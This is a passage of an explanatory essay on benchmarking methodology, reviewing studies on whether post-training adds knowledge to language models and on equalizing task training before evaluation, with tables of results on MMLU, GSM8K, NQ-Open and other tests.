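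The 32-point gap doesn't show what the mathematics copy learned, because practising on GSM8K problems is also training on the test task. To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This is good evidence that later gains on GSM8K come from something other than formatting.

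The supporting statistic is less convincing. Across four stages of training, from no fine-tuning to the full training set, the total number of mistakes in mathematics correlated with reasoning errors at an r² of 0.98, but almost as strongly with formatting errors, at 0.93. Correlations across so few stages are weak evidence about cause.

The results on the news questions bear more directly on premise 3, because they show that fine-tuning can add facts. After training on the events, the already fine-tuned copy answered 81 direct questions correctly, up from 32. That rise is mostly memorisation, since its training included those questions. But its score on the two-step questions, which its training did not include, also rose, from 27 to 55. The claim that "post-training adds little knowledge" therefore describes what developers usually put into post-training, not a limit on what fine-tuning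 can do.

#### The restatement as task complexity

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity they call task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score δ on a task T:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

They then define C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that level of performance. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, the shortest program is long without the weights but short with them.

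A program here is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, which may be a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The researchers use the model itself to compress prompts and training data, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. Standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

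Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. So little information can't contain much mathematics, so most of the ability behind that rise must already have been in the weights. The result strongly supports premise 2 and shows that a very large gain doesn't require new knowledge.

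Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the objection about rising scores by making the target score part of the definition. A short program may bring a model most of the way to its final score, while the last few points need far more information. For example, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. Both sides can therefore accept that scores rise steeply at first and then slowly over a long range of program sizes, but they disagree about whether the slow rise counts against the hypothesis.

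The climb does matter for the argument about test scores, because a real post-trained model has had far more than 545 bytes of training. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, shows how large the gains after the quick early ones may be. The best adaptation of its pretrained version reached 58.4% on GSM8K, and only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's own weights. The post-trained version reached 82.8%. The researchers may have missed better programs, and the post-training included GSM8K's training data. But taken at face value, the 24-point difference is hard to attribute to format. It fits better with Lambert's more cautious position that the elicitation view holds for lighter post-training recipes.

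### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

For factual questions, premise 3 has better support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when fine-tuning data contains facts that are new to the model. They first estimated what knowledge PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, already had. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with four worked examples each. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They used these answers to sort the facts into four groups.

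| Group | How the base model answered | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but a sampled answer sometimes was | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other facts. It learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on a held-out set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. With longer training it did learn them, but its accuracy on the test fell. A simple equation fitted the results well, with an R² of 0.86:

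accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Known examples thus help about as much as unknown ones hurt. When the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone until it had learned them all, its accuracy was 55.8% on highly known test facts, compared with 95.6% at the earlier stopping point, and 3.2% on unknown test facts. Learning where one village is doesn't reveal where another is. This matters for premise 3, because it means that fine-tuning on a collection of facts adds hardly anything to *K* on a test about different facts.

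A post-trained model could therefore score higher than its base model while knowing less. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports one case of apparent forgetting, in which the instruct version of Mistral 7B denied that Facebook had changed its name. A single answer is weak evidence, but Gekhman and colleagues found that the effect can be large under extreme training. They also report that Meta kept the instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pretraining, which is a reason to expect premise 3 to hold fairly well for that model's factual knowledge.

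Gekhman and colleagues also compared training sets of the same size and format that differed only in which facts they contained. Accuracy on the maybe-known test facts was 60.1% after training on highly known facts and 69.9% after training on maybe-known facts. Neither set taught the model the answers to the test. They conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, because the choice of examples affects how well a model can use what it already knows. In the illustrative model, better recall would count as a rise in *F*, although it is a more substantial improvement than learning to print the letter B.

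In another variant, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were ones the model didn't know, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of its answers were correct. It therefore answered 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43% for the model trained on the original answers. If declining to answer counted as true, as it does in TruthfulQA, the score would instead rise from 43% to about 78%. A model can therefore score much higher on a test that gives credit for declining, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

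Later researchers have mostly asked why learning new facts does this damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it learned for unknown examples in training, so if those responses were confident, its answer is too. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it gives the words of the answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. The 2025 paper also criticises earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge in the same training set.

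Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and short factual questions. They did not study reinforcement learning or a broad mixture of tasks of the kind used in instruction tuning. Their evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary supervised fine-tuning adds much general factual knowledge, but it can't establish the same for the longest and most varied post-training runs of 2026.

### Why worked examples in the prompt are a weaker control

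Worked examples in the prompt can show a base model the layout and the kind of answer expected. On lettered HellaSwag questions, a single example closed most of the gap between Mistral-Small's base and fine-tuned versions. A sceptic might argue that testers solved the format problem this way years ago, so any lead that remains after a few examples must be real. The objection has some force against comparisons that give no examples, as in Zhang and colleagues' direct evaluations.

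But a few examples in the prompt can't always replace training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call them a weaker form of adaptation than training on hundreds of thousands of task examples, which newer models have often had. This fits their finding that newer base models keep their lead even when given examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that prompts with examples brought modest gains using very few bits, and that training on a subset of the data did better once longer programs were allowed.

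The choice of examples also adds noise. Gekhman and colleagues' "maybe known" group consists of facts that the base model got right with some sets of four examples and wrong with others. These made up 23% of the facts in their dataset, so a tester who used only one prompt would have marked many of them as gaps in the model's knowledge. For another 17%, the right answer was not the model's most likely answer with any of the ten prompts, but it did turn up in random samples.

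*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* provides the evidence for open-ended answers. It introduced URIAL, which prompts a base model with a set of rules and three carefully written examples of an assistant's replies. On the paper's own test, the Mistral 7B base model scored 4.63 with this prompt, while the official instruct version scored 4.44. This looked like strong support for superficial alignment, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

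In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models. They used MT-Bench, an established test in which a GPT-4 judge scores answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale from 1 to 10. The models are old now, but the pattern in their scores, shown in the table, is informative.

| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Second answer: base with URIAL | Second answer: post-trained |
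|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With three examples, two of the base models match or beat their post-trained versions on the first answer, but the more capable ones don't. All of the base models fall behind on the second answer, some by a wide margin. The URIAL examples contain only single exchanges, so they don't show a model how to answer a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues used two-turn examples instead, the second-answer score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

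Scores rose with more examples, then levelled off after 10 to 30. Bad examples lowered scores sharply. With six well-matched examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first answer. When the researchers moved each answer to the next question, its score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples.

Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from the settings for generating text. When the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model always chose the most likely next word, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 without examples in the prompt and 7.00 with them. The instruct version did about equally well under any settings. Comparing the two models under settings that suit only the instruct version will therefore overstate its lead, even if the prompt contains good examples.

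Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With small, high-quality sets, the two methods scored almost identically on the first answer in MT-Bench, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Worked examples can therefore be an adequate control when the task is a single short question and neither model has had much more practice than the prompt supplies. They are least adequate for the usual comparison, between a base model and a heavily post-trained one. However, MT-Bench mostly measures response quality, so the remaining gaps don't show how much of the post-trained models' advantage comes from familiarity with the format and how much from ability.

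TruthfulQA adds a further difficulty because the examples in a prompt can change what a model asserts as well as how it lays out an answer. Adding more examples of declining to answer will probably raise the truth score, while adding confident answers to obscure questions may lower it. GPT-3's scores under different prompts show that these effects can be large. No choice of examples is neutral, so a base model's score with a few examples partly reflects how cautious or confident those examples are.

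## Giving every model the same task training before the test

A few worked examples in a prompt can't match the practice some models have had in training. Equalization makes up the difference by giving every compared model the same training on format-matched data before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this in their work on training on the test task, and Zhang and colleagues call it train-before-test.

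The alternative would be to find out how much task training each model has already had and correct for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this can't work in general, because developers rarely publish their training data and the methods for detecting what a model has seen are only partly successful. Some task training would be hard to recognise even in published data. The Apple paper *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports higher scores just from choosing which web pages to train on, so an auditor would have found only ordinary web text.

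Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

This approach also has a precedent from the 2010s, when researchers had to fine-tune a language model before they could test it on a benchmark, and they used the same training set for every model. Prompting with worked examples replaced this practice after GPT-3, probably because it was simpler.

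### The procedure

To compare two models by equalization, a tester does the following:

1. Choose training examples that have the same form as the test but different content.
2. Fine-tune both models on the same examples, using enough of them that more would no longer raise the scores.
3. Try several learning rates for each model and keep its best version.
4. Test the fine-tuned models, and also test both models as released.
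5. Compare the gap between the models before and after the training.

Suppose one model leads another by 20 points under direct evaluation and by 3 after both receive the same task training. The training removed 17 points of the lead. The remaining 3 points may reflect better knowledge or reasoning, or training data that didn't match the test well enough.

For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the benchmark's auxiliary training set, which contains about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, object that these questions largely test reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. This difference is an advantage for isolating format familiarity, because questions about a passage give a model practice in answering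 with a letter but teach it little law or anatomy.

The GSM8K data match the test more closely. They combine two public collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, and total about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens.

There is no rule for how much training is enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model on three passes through each dataset, which came to about 300,000 multiple-choice questions or 1.8 million mathematics problems, counting repeats. They updated all of each model's weights and checked that every model's error on the training data fell.

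The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model learns little from the examples, and if it is too high, training can damage abilities the model already had. The learning rate mattered far more than any other setting in these experiments. A rate that suits one model may harm another, so using the same rate for all models is not necessarily fair.

Zhang and colleagues did this more systematically in their later study of 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model for five passes at each of three learning rates, then kept the saved version that scored best on a validation set, which is a group of questions kept out of both training and test. To save computation, they used a method that trains only a small number of weights. The study still required 1,464 final models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

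### Newer and older base models after equal training

In their main experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this training to the 56 base models they also tested with and without answer letters, and used the same regression on computation and date. The gap between newer and older models fell from 7.3 points in the newer models' favor on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K to a statistically insignificant difference of about half a point on each test.

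The change comes mostly from the older models, many of which rose from chance level by ten points or more, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. We would expect this if the newer models had already received much of the same task training.

Pretraining computation also predicted the scores better after fine-tuning. The regression explained 94% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 99% after it. For GSM8K, it rose from 90% to 96%. Scores still closely followed pretraining computation after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not simply erased the differences between models.

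The Pythia models all scored at chance on MMLU as released. After the same task training as the other models, their scores rose with size, following much the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

The average model moved 4.8 places in the rankings on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved 21 places on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the best score for a given amount of pretraining computation had improved since November 2023. Giving every model the same task training shrank this improvement to about a sixth of its apparent size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

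The lead that newer models have after training is not statistically significant, but that does not mean it is zero. In a related regression, which allows a more flexible effect of computation, this lead has a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. Two standard errors either side of the estimates give a range of roughly −2 to +1 points on MMLU and −6 to +6 on GSM8K. The experiment thus rules out all but a small remaining lead on MMLU, but newer models could still be several points better on GSM8K.

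### Checks on the result

Dividing models by date is crude, and something else might have changed around the same time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other groupings. Each "before" figure in the table is the lead of the group named first. The "after" figures give only the size of the difference, not which group is ahead.

| Groups compared, at equal pretraining computation | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
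|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models from after and before November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models from after and before September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models from after and before January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| Base models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Older base models with and without added task training | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
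| Instruct and chat models from after and before November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

Grouping the models by language is useful because the groups don't match those based on date. Several bilingual families, such as Baichuan and InternLM, have models from before November 2023, while Gemma and Llama 3 are newer but mainly English. The bilingual models' lead also disappears after equal training, so the effect isn't specific to one way of grouping the models.

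Comparing older models with and without added task training directly tests the method. The researchers left one copy of each older model unchanged and fine-tuned a second copy of the larger ones on the task data for one pass, which created a lead with a known cause. This lead was slightly bigger than that of the newer models, as expected, because every fine-tuned copy had trained on the task, while some newer models may not have. The researchers then trained both groups of older models on the task data, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

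So equalization can remove an advantage that comes from task training. This was an easy case, however, because the advantage came from the same data that the researchers then gave every model. If a developer had used better examples, or a different kind of training such as reinforcement learning, training every model on those 100,000 questions might not remove that advantage.

The researchers also tested whether newer models resemble older ones with extra task training. They trained a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones using only pretraining computation and benchmark score. It was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. Once the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, its accuracy dropped to about 52% on both. With 56 models and two measurements for each, the classifier could easily miss small remaining differences,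 but the results show no sign of a large one.

#### Learning rates

The first attempt at fine-tuning lowered accuracy for the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Olmo 7B, Olmo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers reduced the learning rate for these models to a tenth of its original value. All of them date from 2024 and belong to the newer group. Keeping the original rate would have understated the newer models' scores and made the two groups look more equal than they were.

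To check whether the remaining settings still favoured older models, they tried five learning rates on the MMLU data, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. They kept the original rate for each older model but gave each newer model the rate that produced its highest MMLU score. Even with this advantage, newer models moved only from half a point behind older ones to half a point ahead, and the difference was still not significant.

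This answer is convincing for the learning rate on MMLU, but the researchers didn't repeat the search on GSM8K, and they didn't search more widely because of the cost. The episode also suggests a risk in comparing base and post-trained models. If heavily trained models are easier to damage, careless task training could narrow the gap by harming the stronger model instead of preparing the weaker one. A tester can guard against this by checking whether either model scores lower after the training than it did as released.

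#### Instruct and chat models

The 36 instruct and chat models show the same pattern as the base models. Newer ones score 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but these gaps shrink to 0.1 and 2.7 after all the models receive the same task training. The gaps before this training are somewhat smaller than those between base models, perhaps because instruction-tuning sets usually include some benchmark data.

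This again compares newer models with older ones, so it doesn't measure how far any of the 36 models outperforms its own base model.

### The causal reading and saturation

That a lead disappears after training doesn't by itself prove that task training caused it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the assumptions they need in a small causal model. Let *N* be 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, *C* its pretraining computation, *T* the amount of task training it has had and *A* its accuracy. A model's date affects both its computation and its task training, and computation may itself affect task training, because a larger body of text probably contains more quizzes. All of these affect accuracy:

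T = f₁(C) + φN + noise

A = f₂(C) + ψN + γT + constant + noise

Newer models can thus be more accurate for two reasons. The indirect effect, γφ, comes through more task training. The direct effect, ψ, covers all other improvements, such as cleaner data or better model designs, except increases in computation.

Nobody outside the companies can observe *T*, but fine-tuning can change it. Suppose that enough fine-tuning sets *T* to the same value *t* for every model. The term γ*t* is then the same for all of them, so any lead that newer models still have at equal computation must be ψ. To find the indirect effect, the researchers subtract each model's accuracy after fine-tuning from its accuracy before. This cancels ψ*N* and leaves γφ as the coefficient of *N*.

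| Effect of being newer, in points (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through task training | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Through everything else | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

On these estimates, task training accounts for essentially the whole lead. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has about the same effect as mixing instruction data into pretraining. The classifier result gives this some support, since older models looked like newer ones after fine-tuning. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning brings every model to the same *t*, which is a strong assumption.

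If one model has already seen 100,000 practice questions and another has seen none, the first will still have seen 100,000 more after both train on another 300,000. If every question raised the score by the same amount, equal training would leave the score gap from that earlier practice unchanged. The method works only if the effect of practice saturates, so that the extra 100,000 questions no longer affect the score.

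How well the same task training evens out differences in earlier practice depends on the amount of training. In an invented example, practice can add at most 20 points to a model's score, and a model gains 20 · (1 − e^(−n/50,000)) points after *n* practice questions. One model starts with no practice and the other with 100,000 questions.

| Questions added for both models | Gain of the unpractised model | Gain of the practised model | Gap |
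|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 20,000 | 6.6 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| 100,000 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 2.3 |
| 300,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

In this example, the two models know the same amount, but a tester who stopped training at 20,000 questions would still find a gap of nearly 12 points and might mistake it for a difference in knowledge. Too little training therefore makes the better-prepared model look better than it is.

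Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer from their result that the benefit of task training had saturated. If training had stopped too early, newer models should have kept part of their lead, but the older ones caught up. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because a real advantage of older models in some other respect could in principle have hidden an incomplete correction. The much larger gains of older models also fit a benefit that levels off.

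Scores that level off as fine-tuning continues would be more direct evidence. The researchers did test the older models partway through fine-tuning, to study emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. For each stage, they estimated how much pretraining computation a model needs to do better than guessing, and measured how well a straight line fits accuracy against the logarithm of computation.

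| Test | Task examples seen | Computation needed to beat guessing | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

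After training on 64,000 examples, a model the size of Pythia 410M could begin to beat guessing on MMLU, which had previously required a model of nearly 7 billion parameters. Neither measure has clearly stopped changing at the largest amounts in the table. The main experiment used far more examples, so its models may have reached saturation, but these measurements don't show that they did. Judging by the GSM8K figures in particular, several hundred thousand examples may not be enough to reach it.

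The amount of task training needed will also differ between models. The newest models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested date from June 2024, and developers have since put more effort into post-training. Three passes through a public dataset may no longer be enough for an unprepared model to match one that has had months of private task training.

### Where the adjustment fell short

Giving every model the same task training worked less well on some harder tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the models they had already fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K and tested them on three benchmarks from Hugging Face's revised leaderboard, without adapting the training data. The benchmarks were MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), and MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics).

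| Benchmark | Lead of newer models before | Lead after | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | Yes |

The lead shrank by only a third on MMLU Pro and by about a fifth on MATH Level 5. The researchers suggest that the practice didn't match these tests well enough. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four, so the models had practised answering A to D but hardly ever E to J. The MATH problems contain many more typeset equations than the mathematics examples used for training.

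They checked the explanation for MMLU Pro by randomly removing six wrong options from every question. With four options, newer models led by 4.9 points before the training and by 1.6 after it, which was no longer significant. Equal training therefore removed two thirds of the lead, compared with one third when the same questions had all ten options and the training data were the same. This is good evidence that a detail as minor as the number of answer letters can determine whether the adjustment works well.

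Familiarity with the test format doesn't explain everything. A lead of 1.6 points may be real but too small to detect with 56 models, and newer models may actually be better at these questions. The researchers made no similar change to MATH Level 5, so the explanation about equations is still a guess.

The training data doesn't have to match the test in every way. When the researchers added answer letters to HellaSwag, the gap between newer and older models trained on MMLU's auxiliary set was only 0.9 points, down from 11.4. HellaSwag's everyday scenes have little to do with MMLU's subjects, but both tests had four lettered options, so matching the answer format seems to have mattered more than matching the topic.

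### Learning the subject along with the format

A different objection is that practice on mathematics problems also teaches mathematics. If an older model catches up with a newer one on GSM8K, the newer one may still have been better at mathematics before the training, which gave the older one a chance to learn the same skill. When a lead disappears, this shows that the training can supply whatever the leading model had, which may include real ability.

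This objection applies less to the MMLU result, because the training questions for MMLU are mostly about reading passages and can't teach much chemistry or history. The newer models' lead still vanished just as completely. The GSM8K result is better evidence that the lead was easy to reproduce than that it was never real.

Zhang and colleagues say that scores after equal training measure a model's "potential", meaning what it can achieve once adapted to a task. They still consider direct evaluation useful for measuring how well a model works as released. Someone choosing an assistant should care about the score as released, since an ability that takes several hundred thousand examples to bring out is not available to a user. The score after equal training is more informative for a researcher asking whether post-training made a model more knowledgeable.

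There is some evidence that the scores after training measure something general and not just how well a model takes to one dataset. Zhang and colleagues ranked their 61 models on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order an average of 76% of the time before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The change was largest for outliers such as NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with written answers, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

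If format familiarity varies from test to test while ability is more general, removing differences in familiarity should make the rankings agree, and they did. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which made agreement easier to achieve because size alone would put many pairs in the right order. Zhang and colleagues had also dropped six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so their results only describe tests on which equal training works reasonably well.

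### Costs, missing data and closed models

Giving every model the same task training takes much more computation than running the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to fine-tune their models, and about 400 hours to evaluate them on all the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues left out models above 14 billion parameters to save computation. Wang and Heckel found that evaluating a model of only 0.6 billion parameters directly on GSM8K took 19 minutes, while training it beforehand took about ten hours, so the whole procedure took about 32 times as long as direct evaluation. The training takes little computation compared with pretraining, but the evaluator has to repeat it for every model and every kind of task.

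Many tests also have no suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and only 37 benchmarks in a widely used evaluation package had that many. AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has no official training set. For a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, a tester would have to pay licensed doctors to write the training examples.

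When there is no official training set, testers must choose a substitute, and the choice can determine the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. The main experiment used far more examples, so some of this variation may be because training stopped well short of saturation. The variation is still a serious problem for anyone who has only a small dataset.

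Their proposed alternative needs one labelled example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, which teaches it the required form. It then answers each of the test's own questions 32 times and receives a reward whenever an answer agrees with the most common one. The training does not use the correct answers to these questions. On GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation. It also raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91.

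Training on test questions could contaminate the results, even without the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were nearly identical, so the models had not gained much from seeing those particular questions.

The method's weaker point is that it rewards agreement. When the researchers skipped the labelled example on the clinical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, which always agreed with each other but were right only 25% of the time. Majority voting is also unsuitable for writing code, because many different programs can be correct and agreement between outputs is little evidence that they work. On a test like TruthfulQA, the most common answer may be a myth, and the method could train a model to repeat it.

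Some models can't be equalized by any version of this procedure, which requires access to a model's weights, or at least a fine-tuning service that allows the same data and settings for every model. The developers of the leading commercial models generally offer only post-trained versions. Without the base models, outsiders can't measure how much post-training raised a truthfulness score, let alone give both versions the same task training.

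Even when model weights are open, if a developer has trained its model on private examples of a task, other researchers may have no comparable data to train the other models on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that a lack of task data is harmless when developers lack it too, but that an advantage from proprietary task data could be difficult to correct.

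## Base models against their own fine-tuned versions after equal training

Two studies from 2026 include both base models and their post-trained versions, so they can show how equal training affects a post-trained model's lead. Zhang and colleagues had 24 such pairs among their 61 models but did not report results for each pair. Wang and Heckel compared base models with versions fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning and found that most of the fine-tuned versions' lead disappeared after equal training.

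### Twenty-four pairs in a ranking of 61 models

Equal training raised the average agreement between benchmark rankings (Kendall's τ) from 0.52 to 0.76. When Zhang and colleagues instead put five worked examples in the prompt, agreement rose only to 0.61.

Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ was only 0.19 before equal training and 0.28 after it. Among the Yi models, which had similar amounts of pretraining computation, τ rose from 0.25 to 0.30. Zhang and colleagues expected lower figures within these groups, because pretraining computation explains most of the difference between models after equal training. A base model and its instruct version have the same size and the same pretraining, so the high overall figure doesn't mean that benchmarks would agree on which of the two is better.

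The rankings themselves reveal more about the pairs. Zhang and colleagues published the order of all 61 models on the factual questions of NQ-Open, before and after every model had trained on the same NQ-Open examples. These are seven of the 24 pairs:

| Pair | Base, direct evaluation | Instruct, direct evaluation | Base, after equal training | Instruct, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
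| Gemma 2 9B | 1st | 17th | 1st | 2nd |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2nd | 24th | 3rd | 4th |
| Yi 6B | 8th | 41st | 19th | 21st |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12th | 43rd | 30th | 35th |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 56th | 44th | 37th | 41st |
| Gemma 7B | 4th | 20th | 8th | 24th |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 51st | 60th | 16th | 29th |

In the first four pairs, the instruct version is far below its base model under direct evaluation but close to it after equal training. The instruct version of Qwen2.5 14B first ranked one place behind Pythia 12B, a much weaker model that scores at chance on lettered MMLU questions. After equal training, it ranked 4th and Pythia 12B ranked 33rd. Differences in preparation can therefore also put post-trained models at a disadvantage, and a tester who relied on direct evaluation here would have concluded that post-training destroys factual knowledge.

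Answer length is a likely cause. If the scoring program accepts only a name or a date, a chat model that replies with a full sentence can be marked wrong. The chat template is probably not the cause, because Zhang and colleagues tried each instruct model with and without one and used whichever setup scored higher on a separate set of questions.

Under direct evaluation, the base model ranked above its instruct version in 18 of the 24 pairs, and the models in each pair were 12 places apart on average. After equal training, the average distance was under five places, and the distance had shrunk for 19 pairs. These positions are approximate because Zhang and colleagues could order models whose scores did not differ significantly to match a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, as closely as possible. A distance of one or two places is therefore no evidence of a real difference, but a distance of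 20 or 30 would be hard to explain this way.

After equal training, the base model still ranked higher than its instruct version in 22 of the 24 pairs, though often by only a place or two. If post-training had added much factual knowledge, we would expect more instruct versions to rank higher once every model had learned the kind of answer NQ-Open requires. The result supports the premise that post-training adds little knowledge, at least for general facts and for models with up to 14 billion parameters released before 2025.

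The base models' small advantage could mean that the instruct versions lost some facts during post-training, or that they learned less from the extra training. The instruct version of Gemma 7B still ranked 16 places below its base model. Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for each model, and they mention incomplete adaptation as one possible reason why results still conflict between some benchmarks.

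The pairs are even closer when all 24 benchmarks count. Zhang and colleagues reduced each model's scores to a single number, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. After equal training, this number accounted for 86% of the variation, up from 70%. Ranked by this number, 18 of the 24 instruct models are within two places of their base model, and all except the instruct version of Gemma 7B are within five. The base model is ahead in 17 pairs. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so it's only weak evidence that post-training lowers what a model can achieve.

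The training is unlikely to have closed these gaps by harming the stronger model, because Zhang and colleagues kept a model's original score when fine-tuning did not improve it. To check whether the training had created the new ranking instead of revealing it, they also measured how well each model, before any extra training, predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have seen. Among base models, the rankings on this measure agreed well with the rankings after equal training, with an average τ of 0.78. Base models therefore already differed in whatever the later rankings measure.

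The average for instruct models was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text even as it raises benchmark scores, so this check can't confirm where the instruct model in each pair belongs.

The ranking after equal training is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model. Qwen1.5 14B, for example, moved from 50th to 14th on NQ-Open after that training. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that uses this method, is meant for such users.

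### Training on the test's own questions

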